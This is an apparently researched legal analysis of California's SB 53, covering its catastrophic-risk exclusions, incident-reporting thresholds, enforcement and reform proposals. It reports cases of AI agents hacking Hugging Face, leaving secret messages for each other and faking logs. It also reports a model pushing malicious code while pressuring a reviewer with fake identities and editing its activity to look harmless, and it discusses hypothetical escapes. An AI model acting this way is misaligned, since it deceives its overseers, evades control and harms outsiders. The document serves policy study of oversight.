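| A model does the same but falsifies its logs to deceive its developer | Only if the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
| A model copies its own weights to an outside server and harms nobody | Only if it also deceived its developer in a way that meets the same condition |
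| A model lies to its developer in a test of whether it will lie | Not as deception |

In the bank example, the developer may not have to report the escape, because nobody is hurt, the model doesn't deceive its developer, and the damage is below $1 billion. It would count as harm from a catastrophic risk only if it is enough that the escape could foreseeably have destroyed more than $1 billion of property. Arnold and Llerena appear to read the law differently.

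### How far the evaluation exception goes

KQED reported that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running when its agents hacked Hugging Face. The law's exception is narrower. It covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, and OpenAI was testing hacking skills. It also covers only the fourth kind of incident, so it wouldn't have applied if a model had injured someone during the same test.

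More evidence of deception came out after OES placed the breach below the reporting threshold. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local. About 700 agents had joined the attack.

In July, Arnold and Llerena could say only that the agents had possibly deceived OpenAI to subvert its monitoring. Faked logs are good evidence that they did. The condition about catastrophic risk is still open to dispute, because the Act refers to "increased" risk without specifying a comparison. The risk could be higher than it was before the deception, or higher than the developer had previously believed. On the second reading, hundreds of agents coordinating an attack and hiding their activity could well qualify, even though the damage was limited.

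### The UK institute's test in July 2026

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested seven models on hacking exercises in simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 acted beyond the test's scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

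In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first security alert and found no resulting real-world harm.

Mythos 5 probably did not evade anyone's control. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone, and no agent tried to break out of the test environment. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. AISI (2026) later treated the behavior as a failure of alignment, which it defines as including a model's respect for "the limits it has been given", but a model can behave badly within the freedom its testers allow without evading their control. The second pathway, which covers unsupervised cyberattacks,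 fits the behavior better.

On the text, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have had to report the test to OES:

| Kind of incident | What happened in the test |
|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of model weights that causes injury | No theft or alteration of weights, and no known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known real-world harm |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No known injury |
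| Deception against the developer | The known deception was aimed at outsiders |

The incident in the last row does not count because of who the model deceived. Mythos 5 deceived people connected with the software project, and when someone challenged its code in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The Act counts only deception against "the frontier developer", which was Anthropic. Even deceiving AISI's staff would not obviously have met that condition. The incident failed this part of the test, which comes before the exclusions, so the exclusions made no difference.

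AISI isn't a frontier developer, so it had no duty to report under SB 53. If the incident had qualified, the duty would have fallen on Anthropic and OpenAI, because a developer must report incidents "pertaining to" its models even when someone else is running them. AISI notified GitHub, where the software project was hosted, and contacted other affected parties. No report to OES is publicly known, but that is weak evidence that nobody filed one, because such reports are exempt from California's public records law.

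The test matters more for what developers must plan for, because it adds to the evidence that unprompted attacks on outsiders are foreseeable. AISI cautions, however, that it saw only a few events under unusual conditions and can't yet estimate how likely they are elsewhere. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat such behavior as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

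### Unreleased models that are hard to contain

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

A model that is hard to contain fits the third pathway closely. If mass harm is foreseeable, a large frontier developer must address the risk in its framework even if it never releases the model. The framework must cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

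Under the incident rules, by contrast, general difficulty in containing a model isn't an incident. A particular escape would be reportable if it injured someone, or if the model deceived its developer in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Axios's account doesn't establish that either happened, and no report to OES about these models is publicly known.

OES may know more than the public, because large frontier developers must send it confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. But the Act requires a summary of "any assessment", so a company that does no assessment has nothing to submit. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies can benefit under laws of this type from skipping assessments or doing them badly. SB 53 partly prevents this by requiring each company to follow its own framework, which must describe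 how it assesses risk from internal use, though a vague framework would weaken that protection.

Even a detailed promise may be hard to enforce. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported a complaint from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group says it didn't. If the group is right, outsiders noticed only because OpenAI had promised to publish the assessments, and they couldn't check a summary sent only to OES.

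Keeping a model in-house also reduces what the public learns about it. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. The Act defines deploying as making the model available to a third party, but excludes access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, so giving a body like AISI access for evaluation doesn't require a report. If a company used its strongest model only for its own research, it might never have to publish a report on that model.

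SB 53 also leaves a gap for models still in training. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run, but the model becomes a frontier model only after its training has used more than 10^26 operations. If the model escapes before then, the incident rules don't apply. OpenAI has asked California to cover models in training, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

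### The exclusions and an escaped model

The public-information exclusion hardly applies to a model's escape, because it covers information that a model outputs, and escaping is conduct. This is true even if the model escaped through a publicly documented software flaw, since the risk comes from what the model did with the flaw. The exclusion also does little for a developer whose model fakes its logs, because the false entries aren't available from any public source.

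The software covered by the other-software exclusion probably includes an agent's tools. Suppose an operator stops an agent, but a scheduling program restarts it and it resumes shutting down hospital equipment. The developer could reasonably blame the scheduler for the restart. But the model itself shut down the equipment, so it contributed materially to any deaths, and the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. The harm might still fall outside the third pathway, because the model did nothing to evade control.

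The developer has a weaker argument if the model itself found and used a flaw in the software meant to contain it. A poorly built test environment makes an escape easier, but it doesn't make the model's contribution trivial. The argument is also weaker if hundreds of agents carried out an attack and removing any one of them wouldn't have changed the result. If they all run on the same frontier model, a court should consider that model's contribution as a whole rather than each copy's.

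The federal-activity exclusion matters when a US agency runs the model. Suppose an agency lawfully tests a model on a secure network, and the model escapes and disables a city's emergency phone lines, causing 60 deaths. The better argument is that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the agency authorized the test but not the escape, and a model that has evaded the agency's control is no longer carrying out the agency's activity. A developer could argue that the risk came from a lawful federal test, but then the exclusion would cover almost anything a model did after escaping from a federal computer.

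AISI's test doesn't raise this problem, because AISI is part of a foreign government. If a US agency had run the test, the developer would have had an extra argument for leaving the risk out of its framework. It would still have had to report a loss of control that injured someone.

### Should developers have to report near misses?

High thresholds keep out trivial reports. Models often break the rules of a test in ways that endanger nobody. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and describe a model that took a screenshot of a fake web app instead of updating the real one. If every such case counted, OES could receive thousands of reports and miss the important ones. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

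Searching for near misses also takes work. After finding four break-ins in its security tests, Anthropic looked for others like them. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed them and found no other cases as severe. A broad reporting duty could discourage such searches, because the companies that looked hardest would have the most to report and might appear the most dangerous.

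But the same search suggests that serious near misses are rare, and four reports would not overwhelm a state agency. Each report would also take little work, since OES's reporting system has to collect only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. A high threshold makes more sense for a burdensome duty, such as an outside investigation, than for writing a few paragraphs.

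Near misses can also reveal the same faults as disasters. For this reason, American pilots have been able to report them confidentially to a system run by NASA since 1976. Several of the cases at AISI were close calls whose outcome depended on human vigilance. If a less careful reviewer had accepted the malicious code, the outcome might have been much worse, but the model would have behaved the same way. If a rule requires reports only after harm occurs, whether an incident is reported depends partly on how alert the intended victims are.

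Arnold and Llerena also object to the current rules on practical grounds, because it is often impossible to tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has increased, without the details a report is supposed to provide. They would require reports of the most serious events, such as a loss of control, even when nobody has been harmed, and would allow more time for those that aren't urgent.

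The Legislature's findings support both sides. One describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", which suggests harm from released products. Another describes reports as a way for the government to respond when dangerous capabilities "emerge", which could happen long before a release or an injury.

Companies can report near misses voluntarily, and some have. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But voluntary disclosure is incomplete. According to Mission Local, agents hijacked a German website in May 2026, and the public learned of OpenAI's connection to the incident only months later, from Reuters.

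The case for reporting near misses is stronger if the law defines them narrowly. A rule requiring a report whenever a model gets past a containment barrier and reaches an outside system would cover the Hugging Face breach but not the faked screenshot. It would miss AISI's test, because the agents already had internet access, so a second rule would need to cover unauthorized attacks on outsiders. Neither rule would require proof of deception or an estimate of catastrophic risk.

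The current rules will also limit what OES can publish. Its annual reports, which begin in 2027, will cover critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first report may leave out the Hugging Face breach, the best-known loss of control of 2026, because OES decided that it did not meet the threshold.

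## Who decides whether an exclusion applies, and who can change it?

The developer usually decides whether an exclusion applies, as part of choosing which risks to plan for. It applies the exclusions when it sets the thresholds in its framework, and again when it assesses each model. No state official takes part in those choices, and California doesn't approve the framework or the assessments in advance. OES did decide that developers didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach, but that was after the breach had happened. If a developer misreads an exclusion, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty. Only the Legislature can rewrite an exclusion.

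### What the developers' frameworks cover

In the Act's findings (AGORA's copy), the Legislature acknowledges that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Four of the five best-known frameworks predate Newsom's signature: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework.

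| Framework | Main risks | How it identifies a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, if the harm is "net new" |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, models that undermine human control | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
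| Meta | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome |
| xAI | Malicious use, loss of control | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, for malicious use |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI, loss of control | Tiers of model capability |

The four older frameworks use their companies' own categories instead of the statutory definition and don't invoke its exclusions. Developers must review their frameworks every year, so later versions may differ.

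These categories are wider than SB 53's in some respects and narrower in others. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all considered the risk of AI helping human hackers, which the second pathway leaves out. Manipulation, another of these categories, isn't in any pathway. But OpenAI listed nuclear and radiological weapons only as a subject for further research, and Meta's framework didn't cover them. OpenAI's figures for severe harm are also far above SB 53's thresholds. A company that relied only on such a framework might therefore fail to cover some catastrophic risks under any reading of the exclusions.

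OpenAI's "net new" condition is the closest of these tests to the public-information exclusion. A harm is net new if nobody could already cause it without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. But the condition compares outcomes, including their scale and cost, while the exclusion compares information. If a model made an attack ten times cheaper by finding an obscure public manual, the exclusion would probably apply because the manual is public. The harm could still be net new, because nobody could have caused it so cheaply before.

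### If the developer misreads an exclusion

Suppose a company's testers find that a model can turn 20 public papers into a complete plan for a chemical weapon. The company decides that the public-information exclusion applies because each step appears in at least one of the papers. It leaves the risk out of its assessment and announces that the model poses no catastrophic risk from chemical weapons.

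On the narrow reading of the exclusion, the announcement is false. The company still has a defense if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was "reasonable under the circumstances". A company that privately believed the risk was covered fails the first condition, and an honest but careless one fails the second. Because no court has ruled on the exclusion, a company that had taken legal advice and recorded its reasons would have a good chance of meeting both.

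The good-faith defense covers only statements. It doesn't apply when a large frontier developer fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own framework, all of which the Act also penalizes. An honest mistake about an exclusion could therefore still lead to a penalty if it left the framework or transparency report incomplete. The developer would reply that its framework only has to describe how the developer "approaches" such risks, and that the framework did so.

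It is also unclear who would have to prove that the exclusion applied. California courts usually require whoever claims an exception to a law to prove that it applies, so the company would have to search for public sources. But the exclusions are part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so the company could argue that the state must prove the risk met the whole definition.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, though penalties for several violations could add up.

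### Could an outsider tell that something was missing?

Readers of a company's documents probably can't tell whether it left out a risk under an exclusion. The Act treats redactions more strictly. A company may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These requirements don't cover a risk left out under an exclusion, because it was never in the document.

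Outsiders can test the model themselves, but only after the company releases it. A chemist could ask it for the weapon plan and then look for a similar one online. If the chemist found nothing comparable, that would be evidence that the risk was covered, but it wouldn't explain why the company had omitted it. The company might have relied on the exclusion, judged that the plan wouldn't work, or never tested for it.

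Comparing companies is a weaker check. If four developers assess radiological weapons and a fifth doesn't, people can ask the fifth why. But a comparison won't reveal a broad reading of the exclusion that all five share.

A whistleblower is more likely than an outsider to know why a company left something out. The employee who decides whether an exclusion applies probably counts as a "covered employee". The Act protects covered employees who warn about a catastrophic risk or report that the company has violated SB 53. The second protection suits this case better, because the first depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the exclusions. An employee who thinks the company misread an exclusion needs only "reasonable cause" to believe that the omission broke the law, and could be protected even if a court later sided with the company.

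The employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, which an employee can use with only a good-faith belief. They must send the employee monthly updates on any investigation and share the reports each quarter with directors and officers, except any the employee has accused. From 2027, the Attorney General will publish anonymized information each year about reports from covered employees.

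Some people who might notice the omission lack these protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. A California Legislature bill analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes. This matters because AI companies often hire outside specialists to test for dangerous capabilities.

### What OES can do

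On its reporting form, OES must ask why an event qualifies as a critical safety incident. A developer that decides an event doesn't qualify files no report, so OES never sees its reasons. OES must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

The Act gives OES no general power to make rules about the definition. OES can adopt regulations that accept a federal reporting standard in place of California's, but it can't issue a binding list of what counts as public information. It could publish informal guidance, and a court might consider it, but the court would decide for itself what the definition means.

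Guidance would still be useful. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others, lists how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident information among the choices that will shape California's system for years. Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined OES. Guidance could include a request for developers to name each exclusion they relied on and explain it in one sentence. This would take little effort, but a developer could refuse because the Act doesn't require it.

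### Complaints and enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no penalty under SB 53 was publicly known, and the known complaints were about broken promises and poor security, not the exclusions.

Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI disputed this, saying the framework's wording was ambiguous. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because of "how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing state law.

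The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI by comparing what the company did with its written commitment. If a company decides that an exclusion applies and writes nothing about the risk, outsiders have no such commitment to check, so the omission is harder to challenge.

On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The suit alleges that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance and that its safety promises are deceptive (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices, whereas SB 53's own penalty clause provides only for fines. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

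A public nuisance claim doesn't depend on SB 53's casualty threshold or its exclusions, so California can sue over an event that the definition leaves out. But such lawsuits usually follow a harm or a public scandal, while SB 53 is supposed to produce information earlier.

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also called the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court could agree without finding that a catastrophic risk was foreseeable, because a break-in at one company is much easier to predict than an attack that kills 50 people.

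The state may struggle to get evidence even after an incident becomes public. California's lawsuit against OpenAI accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). The Attorney General can demand documents under general state law, but SB 53 adds no power to inspect a developer's risk assessments. Investigators would also need a reason to look, and they are unlikely to have one if the company never mentioned the risk.

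### Who can change the wording?

Every year, SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend updates to three of the law's definitions, "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

The list includes neither "catastrophic risk" nor "foundation model", the term that determines which AI systems can't serve as public sources under the public-information exclusion. If the department recommended a lower computing threshold for frontier models and lawmakers adopted it, the Act would cover more models, but the exclusions would stay the same.

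The department can only advise. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust which developers it covered, but not which dangers. The California State Assembly analysis lists the removal of that power among the September 2025 amendments.

That leaves the Legislature to change the exclusions. As Moses explains, California bills usually take effect the following January unless they pass with a two-thirds vote as urgent measures, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not take effect until January 2028. That is slow for a field in which a model can be released and become outdated within a year. But developers need stable definitions to plan around, and an agency with the power to rewrite them quickly could use it to weaken them.

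New York's arrangement is more flexible because its RAISE Act gives rulemaking power to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. An agency's rules can fill in a statute but can't contradict it, so the office could probably explain what "substantially similar form" means but couldn't delete the exclusion containing those words. Its rules wouldn't bind anyone in California, but a developer that sells the same model in both states might prefer one assessment under the stricter rule.

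The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the California, New York and Illinois laws, argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a list of approved safety tests into a statute, but a less persuasive defense of the exclusions, because they let a developer leave out a risk without disclosing that it has done so.

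### Newsom's order and the November recommendations

In Executive Order N-9-26, issued on 18 September 2026, Newsom told state agencies to speed up two new laws on AI auditing and to recommend further measures by 16 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) names four advisers, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study. One proposal before them was to place independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies. According to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026), Newsom asked the experts to consider audits and an emergency shutoff, but his order didn't yet require a shutoff.

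The state published the recommendations on 18 November. Under them, the state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and let officials order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

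Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) lists further proposals, such as cutting the incident-reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and protecting contractors and former employees who blow the whistle. Neither that list nor the governor's summary includes a change to the definition of catastrophic risk or its exclusions.

The recommendations could still change who applies the exclusions:

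- **State standards.** If the state decided which dangers every company must test for, a developer couldn't drop one of them by citing a textbook.
- **Auditors.** An auditor with access to internal assessments could see that the company had set a risk aside, and ask why.
- **Incident reports.** A wider duty to report could include events that fall outside the definition.

All three depend on how lawmakers write the bills. If they define the new duties in terms of "catastrophic risk", the exclusions will limit those duties too. An auditor who checks only whether a company has complied with SB 53 might accept the company's reading of an exclusion without testing it.

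Auditors may also be reluctant to challenge the companies that pay them. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI labs. The recommendations suggest that officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead. The criteria for approving auditors under SB 813, the existing law on voluntary audits, aren't due until May 2027. An audit under that law can be relevant if someone sues the company, but it doesn't settle whether the company is liable.

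Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with them to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". He didn't mention the exclusions in that statement.

### Could federal law replace California's definition?

Congress could override SB 53, but had not done so by early December 2026. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets and expects the federal government to resist any binding safety requirement.

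A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force would have to persuade a court that SB 53 conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute. If a court struck down one of SB 53's provisions, the others would stay in effect.

A federal law could also repeat California's exclusions, as the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act did with the exclusion for other software. If Congress adopted California's wording, federal courts would have to interpret the same undefined terms, and their rulings could influence California courts.

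Federal rules could change what developers must report under SB 53 even without overriding it. Suppose OES accepted a federal standard that required reports of all serious cyberattacks by AI models, with none of the three exclusions. A developer that chose to follow that standard instead of California's incident rules would have to report attacks that SB 53's definition leaves out, and failing to report them would violate SB 53.
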